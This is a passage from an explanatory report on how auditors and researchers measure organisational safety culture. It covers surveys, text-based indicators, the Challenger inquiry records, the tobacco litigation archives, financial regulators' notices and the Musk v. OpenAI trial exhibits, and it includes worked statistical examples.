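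An earlier National Academies report, from 2018, criticised the FAA for nearly the opposite fault, a culture that leaned towards zero risk and held back innovation. That report was about drones, so different parts of the agency may have different cultures. Staff may also have been more cautious than their managers.

Employees' answers to the annual surveys may be less candid than their answers to the one that leaked. In 2019 employees were answering their own agency, and most had little reason to expect the public to read the results. Since then, staff and managers have known that Congress is watching. A rise in scores could mean that the culture has improved or that people have become more careful about what they write.

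### What an auditor can use

Defenders of surveys reply that surveys are meant to start a discussion, so nobody should expect them to predict accidents. *Beyond Compliance* agrees and criticises companies that stop once they decide that "our scores are good enough". This is a fair answer to the Snorre Alpha case, but it also means that a company cannot present a high score as proof that it is safe. If managers tell staff that the survey is only for starting conversations, an auditor has no reason to give the score more weight when the managers send it to a regulator.

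An auditor who receives a staff survey, whether from a power company or an AI developer such as Anthropic, therefore needs more than the average score. The most useful additions are the exact questions, the response rate in each department and the full spread of answers. Results by rank also matter, because the National Academies found that people higher in an organisation tend to view its safety more positively. With these details, an auditor would have quickly identified plant Y's maintenance workers.

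Low scores and specific complaints then become leads to follow up. The FAA employees' claim that companies went over their heads is more useful than any percentage, because an auditor can look for safety decisions that changed after a manufacturer contacted a senior manager. *RNNP*, a series of reports by Havtil, Norway's petroleum safety regulator, includes an example. In 2017 offshore workers' answers about safety culture worsened while the indicators of major-accident risk improved. The regulator sent researchers to interview staff, who said they worried that recent changes had unintentionally made the work riskier.

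The auditor should also ask who paid for the assessment. In 2009 Norway's rail regulator authorised the national rail administration to operate for three years on condition that it improved its safety management, including its culture. Rolfsen (2017), in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, reports that an outside firm, Det Norske Veritas, then assessed the culture and returned about a year and a half later to measure progress. The rail administration had commissioned the firm and had a direct interest in a good result.

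Different methods often give different results even when everyone is honest. Wright and colleagues found that people in workshops gave higher ratings than their own examples justified, while reviews of serious incidents produced lower ratings because they focused on bad behaviour. If a workshop and an incident review both show that staff are afraid to stop a job, the auditor can take that finding more seriously than either rating, because the two methods usually err in opposite directions.

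## Measuring culture from language and working traces

An unobtrusive indicator is a measure of culture taken from existing data, without asking employees anything. Employees who fill in a staff survey know that someone is assessing them and can adjust their answers. They write most of their emails, reports and meeting notes for other reasons. A researcher can learn about a company from those documents without giving its staff a new reason to be careful.

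Webb and colleagues proposed this approach for psychology in a 1966 book, because measuring people can change how they behave. They meant it to supplement surveys. It suits closed organisations because old documents cover years when nobody ran a survey, and an outsider can sometimes get documents from a company that would refuse interviews.

### Do the indicators measure culture?

*Unobtrusive indicators of culture for organizations* (Reader, Gillespie and colleagues, 2020) reviewed research published up to the end of 2017. Of the 2,060 empirical articles on organisational culture it identified, 35 used unobtrusive indicators and 1,043 used surveys. The 35 articles contained 135 indicators from 16 kinds of data source. Some were counts of words in annual reports, emails or employees' online reviews. Others came from what companies did, such as how they rewarded executives.

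The reviewers then judged each indicator's construct validity, which is how well it measures what it is supposed to measure. The number of lawsuits against a company, for example, is a doubtful measure of its integrity, because it may depend more on the people who sue than on the company.

Two psychologists first judged whether each of the 135 indicators reflected values that a group shared, and 81 passed. The reviewers then checked whether the original article had shown that the measurement was sound, and whether the indicator was related to some independent outcome. They rated an indicator "promising" if it passed one of these tests and "good" if it passed both. In total, 48% were promising or good.

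That figure probably overstates how well the indicators work, because it depends on tests in published articles, and researchers are less likely to publish an indicator that turned out to be unrelated to anything. The results also varied by subject, with only 16 of the 38 indicators of integrity reflecting shared values, compared with 19 of 20 for a company's focus on results. The reviewers sorted the indicators using two standard models of culture, neither of which has a heading for safety.

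In *Developing a battery of measures for unobtrusive indicators of organisational culture*, Reader and Gillespie (2022) applied 83 indicators from seven data sources to 312 large European companies, aiming to measure eight dimensions of culture. The indicators distinguished between companies and between industries. One dimension, customer focus, was associated with companies' return on capital. If the researchers tested all eight dimensions at the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce at least one such link about a third of the time.

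The indicators of company culture clustered by data source, so the researchers could not combine them into reliable dimensions. If a company has a single culture, its integrity score from executives' speeches should agree with its score from employees' reviews. The researchers think the sources differ because managers speak to investors while employees write the reviews, and the two groups have different priorities and experiences.

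Indicators from one source could also agree without measuring culture, because a talkative chief executive may use more words about every value and a contented employee may praise everything. A researcher could test this by scoring two kinds of text written by the same people, such as employees' reviews and their emails. If the scores agreed, the difference between groups would be the better explanation. Until someone settles the question, an investigator should keep the sources separate instead of averaging them.

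A later paper, *Extracting organizational culture from text* (2024), looks more encouraging. It describes a dictionary of words and phrases for measuring six dimensions of culture that researchers usually study with surveys. The dimensions were related to one another in text much as they are in surveys, with a similarity above 0.9 in some kinds of text (1 would be a perfect match). But text and surveys can both show, for example, that strict companies pay less attention to their staff's welfare, and still give different results for which companies are strict.

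### Scoring what executives say

In *Measuring Corporate Culture Using Machine Learning*, Li et al. (2018) scored companies on innovation, integrity, quality, respect and teamwork using 217,387 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives present their company's results to financial analysts and answer questions. They chose these calls partly because more than half of the top executives in an earlier survey had named the current chief executive as the main influence on their company's culture.

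The researchers began with a few seed words for each value, such as "collaboration" and "cooperation" for teamwork. Executives can express the same idea in many other ways, so the team used a word embedding model to find more terms. The model turns each word into a list of numbers summarising which other words tend to appear near it. Words with similar neighbours usually have similar meanings. The team illustrates this with an example that counts how often five words appear near each of three others.

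| | share | fruitful | joint | oversight | proper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| collective | 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| partnership | 3 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| governance | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 9 |

Cosine similarity measures how alike two rows are. For rows *a* and *b*, it is:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The length of a row is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The similarity between "collective" and "partnership" is 77 ÷ (8.19 × 9.70), or 0.97. The similarity between "collective" and "governance" is 0.13, so the program treats "partnership" as the closer synonym.

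The real model used 100 numbers for each word. For each seed word, the team took the 20 most similar words, and then the 20 most similar to each of those. Two seed words gave up to 800 candidates, of which the team kept the 500 closest to the average of the two. The team also dropped names and the 2,000 most common words, and removed 340 of the remaining 2,244 entries by hand, mostly ones that were too broad or specific to one industry.

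Finally, they counted how often each company's executives used the words in the dictionary. The 2018 version counted every word equally, but *lmsy_w2v_rfs*, a software package for the version published in 2021, uses weights:

score = sum of (count of each dictionary word × its weight) ÷ total words

Analysts often give more weight to words that few documents contain. Suppose a transcript of 10,000 words contains "joint" 20 times, with a weight of 1, and "co-develop" five times, with a weight of 4. Its teamwork score is (20 + 20) ÷ 10,000, or 0.4%. Without weights it would be 0.25%.

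The team scored only the question-and-answer part of each call, because lawyers may have vetted the opening presentation. They compared the scores with outside evidence. Companies with high innovation scores held more patents and spent more on research. Those with high integrity scores were less likely to restate their accounts later or to have backdated their chief executive's share options. The dictionary also did better on these tests than a simple count of the seed words or scores based on annual reports.

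The respect score did worse. It was no longer linked to an outside rating of diversity once the team took the other four scores into account, while innovation, integrity and teamwork mostly still were. The score may therefore measure something other than respect. Aetna, a health insurer, and Apollo Education Group were among the companies that ranked highest for it throughout the period, and such companies may use considerate language because they sell care or teaching.

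Li, Mai and colleagues report in the published version that their scores correlate with efficiency, risk-taking and firm value. Good performance could explain some of these correlations, since executives find it easier to talk about innovation when business is good. At best the method measures what leaders emphasise to investors, so a company could score well on integrity even if its staff thought its leaders dishonest.

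### Advertised and perceived values

The five values came from the economists Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2015), who studied how the large American companies in the S&P 500 describe themselves on their websites. About 80% advertised innovation, 70% integrity and 50% teamwork. A claim that most companies make is weak evidence of a company's culture, as is a clean self-report.

The economists also worried that advertised values may not match those that employees perceive and uphold, so they used a survey in which employees judged their top managers. According to Li's summary, companies whose employees saw more integrity at the top were worth considerably more. This does not prove that integrity raised their value, because employees may think better of their managers when the company is doing well.

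Employees' online reviews allow a similar comparison without a new survey. *Measuring Culture in Leading Companies* (Sull, Sull and Chamberlain, 2019) analysed 1.2 million anonymous reviews from Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers. Employees rated Amazon well on customers and innovation, which its official culture emphasises, but were much less positive about how it respected its workers.

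Staff at the bank Wells Fargo opened more than two million accounts that customers had not authorised. In the years before the scandal, its employees were nearly twice as likely as those at other large banks to mention integrity in their reviews, but half as likely to describe their employer's ethics positively.

These reviews are better evidence than a published list of values, because the writers had little reason to flatter the bank. But Sull and colleagues picked this example after the fraud was known. To calculate a likelihood ratio, an investigator would also need to know how many honest banks had equally bad reviews.

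The average company had 2,182 reviews, equal to about 4% of its workforce. Sull and colleagues compare this favourably with political polls, which question a far smaller share of voters, but the comparison is misleading because reviewers volunteer rather than being chosen by a pollster. Glassdoor does limit employees to one review per company a year, and it asks visitors to write a review before they can read others, which brings in people with moderate opinions. One of the three researchers was Glassdoor's chief economist, so he had an interest in judging the data favourably.

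### Cultural fit in emails

Executives on earnings calls and employees on review sites address outsiders. Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues (2016), in *Enculturation Trajectories and Individual Attainment*, instead obtained 10.24 million emails that employees of an American technology company sent one another between 2009 and 2014. They analysed the language of 601 people to measure cultural fit, defined as how closely a person's language matched that of the colleagues they exchanged emails with.

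First, a standard program sorted the words into categories such as pronouns, negations and emotional terms. This reduced the influence of subject matter, so two engineers would not seem alike just because they were discussing the same machine. For each month, the researchers then compared the mix of categories in the messages a person sent with the mix in those she received. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with nothing in common:

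divergence = ½ D(sent, average) + ½ D(received, average)

D(p, m) = sum over categories of p × log₂(p ÷ m)

fit = −log(divergence)

Here "average" means the midpoint of the two mixes. In an invented example with three categories, a new employee writes "we" less often than her colleagues do.

| | "We" words | "I" words | Negations | Divergence | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages she receives | 50% | 30% | 20% | | |
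| Messages she sends in month 1 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.085 | 2.5 |
| Messages she sends in month 6 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.009 | 4.7 |

New employees at the technology company took about a year, on average, to reach the typical level of fit. Those with low fit had a 46% chance of being dismissed within three years, four times the chance for those with median fit. Those with high fit had a 48% chance of promotion to manager, compared with about 32% for those with median fit.

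People who later resigned followed a different path from those who were dismissed. Their fit at first rose as it did for colleagues who stayed, but began to fall about halfway through their time at the company. Srivastava and colleagues infer that these employees had become less attached to the company, while those who were dismissed had never won their colleagues' acceptance. The researchers could not observe what anyone was thinking, and the data come from one firm.

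The pattern is also less useful for prediction than it looks, because the researchers could find the halfway point only by knowing when each person left. A manager watching the scores month by month could not tell a lasting decline from a temporary one.

The score measures conformity, which is the main difficulty for an investigator of safety culture. Someone who adapts quickly to a careless team will score as well as someone who adapts quickly to a careful one, and a person who objects to carelessness may score badly. The method could still help find subcultures. The researchers suggest comparing every pair of employees and combining the results by department, which would show whether a company has groups that write very differently. An investigator would then have to read the messages or ask the employees to learn what the groups disagree about.

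### Coding text with language models

Counting words ignores their order, so a dictionary may treat "we never cut corners" and "we always cut corners" alike. A language model can take the whole sentence into account. Models trained on employee reviews that people had labelled matched human evaluators' classifications of further reviews 17 to 30 percentage points more often than dictionaries did. Newer models can also process large amounts of text. Damavandi, Mai and Astvansh (2025) used one to score managers' words on earnings calls for 254,522 company-quarters, though they measured how much managers emphasised marketing, not company culture.

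Accuracy can be misleading when what an investigator is looking for is rare. Suppose people label 1,000 internal messages and find that 50 of them raise a safety concern. A model flags 60 messages, 30 of them correctly, and so misses 20 real concerns. It agrees with the people on 95% of the messages, but so would a program that answered "no concern" every time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

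kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The model and the people would agree on 89.6% of messages by chance, given how often each answers "yes", so the model's kappa is (0.95 − 0.896) ÷ 0.104, or about 0.52. The program that always answers "no" has a kappa of 0. People also disagree with one another. The two psychologists in Reader and colleagues' review agreed on 87% of their decisions about which indicators reflected shared values, so an investigator should measure how well human coders agree before judging a model against them.

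The wording of the instruction can change the count as well. A model might flag 60 messages when asked whether the writer "raises a safety concern" and 140 when asked whether the writer "expresses any doubt about safety". Both counts could be reasonable, but a company that chose its wording after seeing the results could report whichever number it preferred. An auditor can fix the wording in advance, try several versions on the same messages, and report how far the results vary. The auditor should also keep using the same version of the model, because a change in the count caused by a software update could be mistaken for a change in culture.

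Errors do most damage when their rates differ between the groups an investigator is comparing. Suppose two departments each write 50 messages that raise concerns. If the model recognises 80% of them in one department but only 40% in the other, where engineers write in abbreviations, it will find 40 concerns in the first and 20 in the second. An investigator could then mistake poor detection for fewer problems, as can also happen with incident reports. To avoid this, people need to check a random sample of messages from each department, including some that the model did not flag.

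### Where the measures fail

Every measure of this kind depends on what people chose to write, usually with a reader in mind. *Construct Validity of Unobtrusive Measures of Organizational Ethical Climates* (2021) describes three measures based on words in large American companies' letters to shareholders. The measures agreed with well-known rankings of corporate reputation, which the researchers treat as support for the measures. However, a skilled publicity department could produce both an ethical-sounding letter and a good reputation, so the agreement is weak evidence about how the company behaves.

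Internal messages have readers too, and people who expect trouble can stop writing things down. For example, engineers might discuss failed tests in 40 emails a month until a manager tells them to telephone instead, and the number falls to five. A program that counts worried messages would record an improvement. An investigator might notice more calendar entries for calls, or replies that say only "ring me", but could not recover what the engineers said. Deleted messages cause the same problem, unless a court later obtains copies from someone who kept them.

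Researchers also leave out whole messages. Srivastava and colleagues excluded every email exchanged with the company's lawyers. This was reasonable in a study of how new employees fit in, but an investigator looking for known hazards might find the frankest discussion in those emails.

Counting a word can miss people who discuss the topic in other terms, and can include uses where the word has a local meaning. Nearly 80,000 of the employees in Sull and colleagues' data discussed integrity, but fewer than 5,000 used the word. The others wrote about "shady" conduct or cutting corners. At the delivery company Instacart, a "shopper" is a worker, while at most companies it is a customer. In a nuclear plant's emails, "safety" may be part of the name of a valve, and at an AI company it may be the name of a team. A count of the word could therefore rise because of a repair or a reorganisation.

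Sull and colleagues checked each term by having two people read at least 20 reviews that used it. They kept terms that had the intended meaning at least 90% of the time and dropped those below 30%. They refined the rest, for example by ignoring "vision" in sentences that also mentioned dental insurance. An outsider would find this check harder to do for a closed organisation, because the people who know what its words mean all work there.

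Staff may change what they write once they know that someone is analysing their messages. They can add the word "safety" to their emails, much as they can pad a count of incident reports, or express their doubts elsewhere. People probably find it harder to control their pronouns than their subject matter, so a measure of style may stay reliable for longer than a count of topics. But style is less directly related to what a safety investigator wants to know.

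### The cost to privacy

Analysing messages exposes people who never agreed to take part. Work emails may mention illness, family trouble or a complaint about a manager, and a program has to process all of them to find the few that concern safety. Employees who learn of the analysis may be reluctant to put warnings in writing, which would harm both the investigation and the organisation's safety.

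The scores can also harm individuals. Srivastava and colleagues' method gives each employee a monthly figure that is linked to dismissal. A manager could use these figures to pick out people who do not write like their colleagues, and these might include newcomers, foreigners and dissenters as well as poor workers. As with staff surveys, removing names gives limited protection in a small team.

To protect employees' privacy, Srivastava and colleagues kept the emails on secure servers at the company, excluded messages to outsiders, and deleted the text and all identifying details after their programs had processed the messages. An auditor could also report results only for groups above a minimum size and withhold individual scores from managers. But as with anonymous incident reports, these protections make the findings harder to check. With the text deleted, nobody could reread an employee's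 messages to see whether a fall in her score reflected a loss of attachment or just a month of writing to a different department.

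## What records opened after a failure can prove

Researchers who analyse a company's emails usually need its permission, and the company can set conditions. An accident inquiry, a lawsuit, a police seizure or a leak can open the same kind of records without the company's consent. These records are valuable evidence because the people who wrote them rarely expected a judge or a journalist to read them.

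Someone has still selected the records. An inquiry asks for papers about the part that broke, lawyers look for messages that will win their case, and a leaker copies files that support a grievance. Records chosen this way tend to make the organisation look worse than it is, which is the opposite of the usual bias in what managers choose to publish.

### The Challenger launch decision

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber-like seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of a booster rocket, letting hot gas escape. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch in the cold forecast for the morning. Thiokol's managers then reversed the advice, and NASA went ahead.

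President Reagan appointed a commission to investigate, led by William Rogers, a former attorney general. Its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, published that June, called the launch decision flawed. It found that the senior officials who approved the launch did not know that Thiokol had first advised in writing against launching below 53°F (12°C), or that its engineers still objected after their managers had changed position. The commission thought it highly unlikely that these officials would have approved the launch if they had known all the facts.

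The evidence about the Challenger accident came from NASA's paperwork and public testimony. Since December 1982, NASA had listed the booster O-rings as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after damage to an O-ring seal, the agency placed a "launch constraint" on later flights. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, waived it six times in a row before Challenger, and the officials above him did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

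Mulloy testified that everyone had known about the O-ring problem and that the papers from the pre-launch reviews would confirm it. The commission found no mention of the problem in several inches of paper from Challenger's reviews. Mulloy was therefore wrong about the papers, but managers may have left the problem out either to hide it or because they no longer thought it worth mentioning. The commission's report somewhat supports the second explanation, since it concludes that neither Thiokol's management nor NASA's project managers believed the damage was critical.

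Testimony alone could not settle what people had meant. NASA managers Judson Lovingood and Stanley Reinartz were on the same telephone call with Thiokol the afternoon before the Challenger launch, but Lovingood remembered a recommendation to delay, while Reinartz remembered only questions that needed looking into. Reinartz did confirm that it was his decision not to tell the next level of management.

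### How NASA came to accept damage

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger accident in 1986 as a case of organisational misconduct, but the records changed her mind (Vaughan, 2004, *Theorizing disaster*). She first relied on the 250-page opening volume of the commission's report, which presented warnings that managers seemed to have ignored and rules they seemed to have broken. In the thirteenth month of her study, she checked three of the most controversial cases against NASA's procedures and found that staff had followed the rules in all of them.

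She then worked through the material behind the report. The National Archives held over 122,000 pages of NASA documents and about 9,000 pages of interviews by government investigators with 160 people, nearly 60% of whom had never testified in public. She also obtained engineering risk assessments for every shuttle launch and interviewed key NASA and Thiokol staff herself. In several cases she interpreted the same record differently than the commission did.

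| Record | The commission's reading | Vaughan's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Charts calling O-ring damage an "acceptable risk" | The commission member Richard Feynman compared the flights to Russian roulette | A NASA procedure from 1981 led engineers to use the phrase for every part of the shuttle |
| Waivers of the launch constraint | Managers ignored a safety rule | A waiver was a signed exception that followed an extra review |
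| A 1977 memo by the NASA technician Leon Ray | Ray called the booster design unacceptable | Ray called "no change" to the design unacceptable and listed ways to fix it |
| A 1985 memo by the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly | Boisjoly gave an urgent warning of "catastrophe" | "Catastrophe" was an official category that covered over 700 parts |

The disagreement over Ray's memo is the easiest to settle, because anyone can read the sentence. The charts show why an outsider needs to see ordinary records as well as suspicious ones. If engineers wrote "acceptable risk" about every part, the phrase's appearance on the O-ring charts does not show that they were unusually reckless about O-rings.

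Vaughan's reading of Boisjoly's memo is less convincing, because Boisjoly wrote of the loss of human life and of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight. NASA and Thiokol staff may well have used "catastrophe" as a technical term, and Vaughan found that they expressed real worry in euphemisms such as "a bad day", but Boisjoly could have used the official term and still meant it.

Vaughan called the process she found the normalisation of deviance. When engineers first found unexpected damage to an O-ring, they treated it as a possible sign of danger. They analysed it, sometimes made a repair, and judged the remaining risk acceptable. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* gives the example of a heat-resistant putty that engineers used as an extra sealant. When the next shuttle returned safely, its flight became a precedent for accepting similar damage.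 The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves prepared many of the charts that justified earlier flights.

An invented example shows why such a process is hard to see from inside. A pump is supposed to run with no wear on its seal. Staff find 1 mm of wear, study it and set 1 mm as the limit. After a year without trouble they raise the limit to 1.5 mm, and later to 2 mm. Each change is small and has the right signatures, yet the plant now accepts damage that the designers had ruled out. An investigator who compares each limit only with the previous one will miss this, so the comparison has to include the original design.

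Vaughan gives two main reasons why nobody stopped the process at NASA. First, budget cuts had put pressure on the launch schedule, and managers and engineers had learned in their profession to treat compromises between safety, cost and schedule as normal. Second, the people responsible for oversight depended on the engineers for information. Thick packages of charts and day-long arguments at the lowest review shrank to two pages and ten minutes at the top one.

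The Rogers Commission's account is closer to Vaughan's than she suggests. In its chapter on the history of the boosters, the commission also wrote that NASA and Thiokol failed to recognise the problem, failed to fix it and "finally treated it as an acceptable flight risk". Vaughan found that the waivers followed the rules, but the commission's complaint about communication could still be right, because a manager can properly sign a waiver that his superiors never hear about.

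The two explanations differ more on how to prevent another accident. If a few managers had broken the rules to meet a deadline, NASA could have addressed the problem by replacing them. Vaughan argued that new people in the same jobs would have faced the same pressures and made similar decisions.

Vaughan sent her draft to the people she had interviewed. They corrected minor facts, and only Boisjoly rejected the interpretation, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets." The others' agreement is weak support, because most people would rather have made an honest mistake than committed misconduct. Boisjoly also had a personal stake, since the commission's version gave him more credit. But he had a point, because a shared culture explains why most people accepted the risk better than it explains why some objected that night.

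Vaughan also found a gap in her own work. No woman had taken part in the engineering decisions, so the archive contained no woman's view of them. She had rejected the idea of a macho, risk-taking culture because NASA often delayed launches, and she did not look for women elsewhere in the agency who might have told her more.

### Hindsight and the missing comparison

Vaughan does not accuse the commission of bad faith. It had three months, so it relied on investigators who summarised the evidence and suggested witnesses, and its members searched the document database by name and keyword. They knew how the flight had ended and looked for the decisions that had led to that outcome. Fifteen working engineers had joined the teleconference on the eve of the launch. The commission called the seven who had opposed launching and none of those who had favoured it, so the public heard a simpler argument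 than the one that had taken place.

People who know an outcome tend to see it as more predictable than it was, which is called hindsight bias. The commission's searches made this bias worse, since a search for "O-ring" finds every warning about O-rings and none of the warnings about parts that never failed.

Organisations that did not fail are missing from the evidence for the same reason. Suppose 10 of 100 organisations have a serious accident, and someone could search the files of all 100 for a written warning that managers had not acted on.

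| | Files with an ignored warning | Files without one |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations that had an accident | 9 | 1 |
| Organisations that did not | 45 | 45 |

Investigators normally open only the ten files in the first row, those of organisations that had an accident. Nine of these contain an ignored warning, so investigators may greatly overestimate how often such warnings lead to disaster. Of all 54 organisations with an ignored warning, 9 had an accident, or about 17%, compared with 10% of all organisations. An ignored warning is therefore some evidence of danger, with a likelihood ratio of 1.8. If 81 of the 90 safe organisations had also ignored a warning, finding one would not change the estimated chance of an accident.

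Investigators can seldom open the files of organisations that did not fail, but they can make comparisons within the one that did. Vaughan compared the O-ring charts with those for other parts, and the decision to launch Challenger with the decisions behind earlier launches that ended safely. An investigator at a chemical plant could pick ten maintenance decisions at random from the years before an explosion and study them as closely as the fatal one. If managers handled all ten the same way as the fatal one, the fault probably lies in the plant's normal habits.

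A prediction made before a failure also avoids hindsight. At the end of her 1996 book, Vaughan warned that NASA's leaders were again cutting budgets and making economy and production priorities. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. Foam had come off on earlier flights without causing disaster, and NASA staff had come to see it mainly as a maintenance problem. During the flight, engineers asked for photographs of the wing, but managers did not obtain them.

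The Rogers Commission called the launch decision a contributing cause of the Challenger accident. The Columbia investigators went further and gave NASA's history and culture as much weight as the foam. They could also compare two accidents at the same agency, 17 years apart, and they found a similar pattern involving a different part and mostly different people, which makes it harder to blame a few individuals.

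However, the Columbia report does not independently confirm Vaughan's theory, because the investigators consulted her and partly followed her advice. Her prediction gave no date or cause, and the shuttle was dangerous enough that another accident was likely on almost any theory. The better support for her view is that NASA had again come to accept a known kind of damage.

### What lawyers choose from an archive

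The commission selected evidence badly because it was in a hurry, whereas lawyers in a lawsuit select it on purpose. The best-known result is the tobacco industry archive at the University of California, San Francisco, which contains more than 14 million documents. Some of the earliest came from Merrell Williams, a paralegal who secretly copied the papers of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson while working for one of its law firms. Far more came from lawsuits, especially one brought by the state of Minnesota. In 1998, legal settlements required the companies to make the documents public.

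Lawyers on both sides shaped the collection. Minnesota's lawyers asked for papers on subjects that would help their case, such as nicotine, disease and marketing to young people. The companies' lawyers decided which papers fitted each request and withheld some as confidential legal advice. The share of the archive that concerns teenagers therefore reflects what the plaintiffs asked for, and cannot show how much time tobacco executives spent thinking about teenagers.

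The archive is much better at proving what particular people knew. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer, wrote that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In 1994 its chief executive told Congress he believed nicotine was not addictive. Yeaman's memo proves that a senior person at the company had held the opposite view three decades earlier, and would do so even if every other document in the archive were harmless. It does not prove that most staff agreed with him.

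Researchers usually search the archive in stages. They start with a few obvious words, note the names, project titles and code words in the documents they find, and search for those next. They also use the page numbers that lawyers stamped on each sheet to look up the papers filed on either side of a useful document. They stop when new searches mostly return papers they have already seen.

Searching records opened after a failure is a good way to find a story, but it doesn't reliably show how typical that story was. Researchers can reduce the risk of picking only the worst documents by publishing their search terms and reading the replies to a memo as well as the memo. They can also look for documents that contradict their argument, and check the company's claims and plans against outside sources such as advertisements. They need to find out whether anyone acted on a document, since a company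 may have turned down a shocking campaign that its advertising agency proposed.

### Thirty messages out of three million

A random sample can show how typical a damaging document is. In an invented example, a company hands over 3 million internal messages in a lawsuit, and the opposing lawyers present 30 in which staff joke about skipping safety tests. The company replies that this is one message in 100,000. An independent expert then reads 3,000 randomly chosen messages and finds no such jokes.

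The company's percentage is a minimum, because the lawyers may have missed other messages or stopped searching once they had enough. The expert's result sounds reassuring but allows for many more than 30. If 0.1% of all the messages were damaging, a random sample of 3,000 would still miss every one of them about 5% of the time:

chance of finding none = (1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Statisticians treat 0.1% as the upper limit at 95% confidence, which they can quickly calculate by dividing 3 by the sample size. Out of 3 million messages, that is up to 3,000.

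| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers present 30 damaging messages | At least 30 exist, and their writers and readers knew what they contained | How many more there are |
| A random sample of 3,000 contains none | There are probably no more than about 3,000 | Whether there are 30 or 3,000 |
| Both together | There are probably between 30 and about 3,000 | Whether the jokes reflect a habit |

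The two findings are consistent. If the 30 messages the lawyers found were the only ones, a random sample of 3,000 would contain none of them about 97% of the time. The expert would have to read about 285,000 messages to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

A narrower sample is more useful. Suppose 20,000 of the messages are about safety tests, and the expert reads 3,000 and finds no jokes about skipping them. The upper limit for that group then falls below 20. The lawyers already have 30, which would suggest that their messages came from outside the group or that the expert failed to recognise some.

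All these calculations assume that the expert recognises every damaging message and that the company kept and handed over everything.

The rate also matters less for some claims than for others. One message in which the chief executive orders staff to falsify a test is serious however many harmless messages surround it. For claims about culture, counting decisions is often more useful than counting messages. An investigator could take 40 times when a safety test threatened to delay a product and count how often managers waited for the result. If they went ahead without it 25 times, that would be better evidence of their priorities than any number of jokes.

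### Inquiries into trading misconduct

Regulators' published findings have been through another round of selection, since investigators decided what to include. Leaver and Reader (2017), in *Safety culture in financial trading*, studied banks using ten Final Notices from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. The regulator issues these when it penalises a firm or an individual, explaining what they did and why it broke the rules. The cases included interest-rate rigging, unauthorised trading and false prices, with fines from £5.6 million to £222 million.

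Leaver and Reader began with a checklist of five aspects of safety culture, drawn from studies of industries such as aviation and oil. Leaver marked every passage in the ten notices that matched one of these aspects, and Reader repeated the coding for five of the notices. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, varied widely.

| Aspect of safety culture | Share of coded passages | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
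| Communication | 25% | 0.62 |
| Systems | 21% | 0.53 |
| Management's commitment to safety | 19% | 0.80 |
| Handling of risk | 19% | 0.26 |
| Rules and regulations | 17% | 0.67 |

The coders agreed well about management's commitment but poorly about the handling of risk, so the figure for risk handling is weak evidence. Their agreement on the 25 finer categories was consistently low.

Some labels also fit badly. Leaver and Reader quote someone at Barclays who said, "if you breathe a word of this I'm not telling you anything else", as an example of staff being unable to speak up. The speaker sounds more like someone protecting a secret than an employee afraid of a manager, though the remark may indicate a culture of secrecy.

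The study shows how misconduct got past the banks' controls. At the Swiss bank UBS, support staff were supposed to question discrepancies in traders' records but instead helped the traders clear them. At Credit Suisse, high-earning traders had enough influence to play down pricing errors. In all ten cases the regulator criticised managers for too little scrutiny. These details make it hard to blame each scandal on one dishonest trader.

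The study also found that the notices repeatedly described bonuses and promotions that rewarded risky behaviour, a subject missing from the checklist and the safety culture studies behind it. This finding deserves more weight than the others because the researchers had not set out to look for it.

The other findings were harder to avoid. One of the Barclays notices, for example, penalised the bank for failing to control its affairs with adequate risk management systems, so a researcher reading it would naturally find inadequate systems. Leaver and Reader also kept the parts of the checklist they found in the notices and proposed dropping or retesting those that rarely appeared, so the results could refine their theory but could hardly refute it.

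The notices also don't show whether these weaknesses caused the misconduct. All ten cases came from banks that the regulator had punished, and a bank with equally poor communication but no scandal would not have received a notice. The cases came from only six banks, with three from UBS. Leaver and Reader deliberately picked large penalties and only one case of each type, although they call the sample varied and random. They acknowledge that the accuracy of the notices is hard to confirm and that nobody has yet tested whether the checklist predicts misconduct.

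Researchers could test it by scoring banks before anyone knows which will get into trouble. Reader's later work with Gillespie, *Developing a battery of measures for unobtrusive indicators of organisational culture*, came closer to such a test because its sample included companies that had not failed. They left the causes of organisational failure to future research.

### The exhibits in Musk v. OpenAI

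A lawsuit opened some of OpenAI's records in 2026. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, gave it $38 million and left in 2018. He later started a competitor, xAI. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, claiming they had "stolen" a charity by moving to a structure with a for-profit arm. He also sued Microsoft for helping them.

The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that the parties submitted hundreds of pages of private emails, text messages and internal meeting notes as evidence, including Brockman's personal diaries. The evidence also included texts in which Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, discussed a possible joint bid for OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, and Shivon Zilis, a former board member, were among the witnesses.

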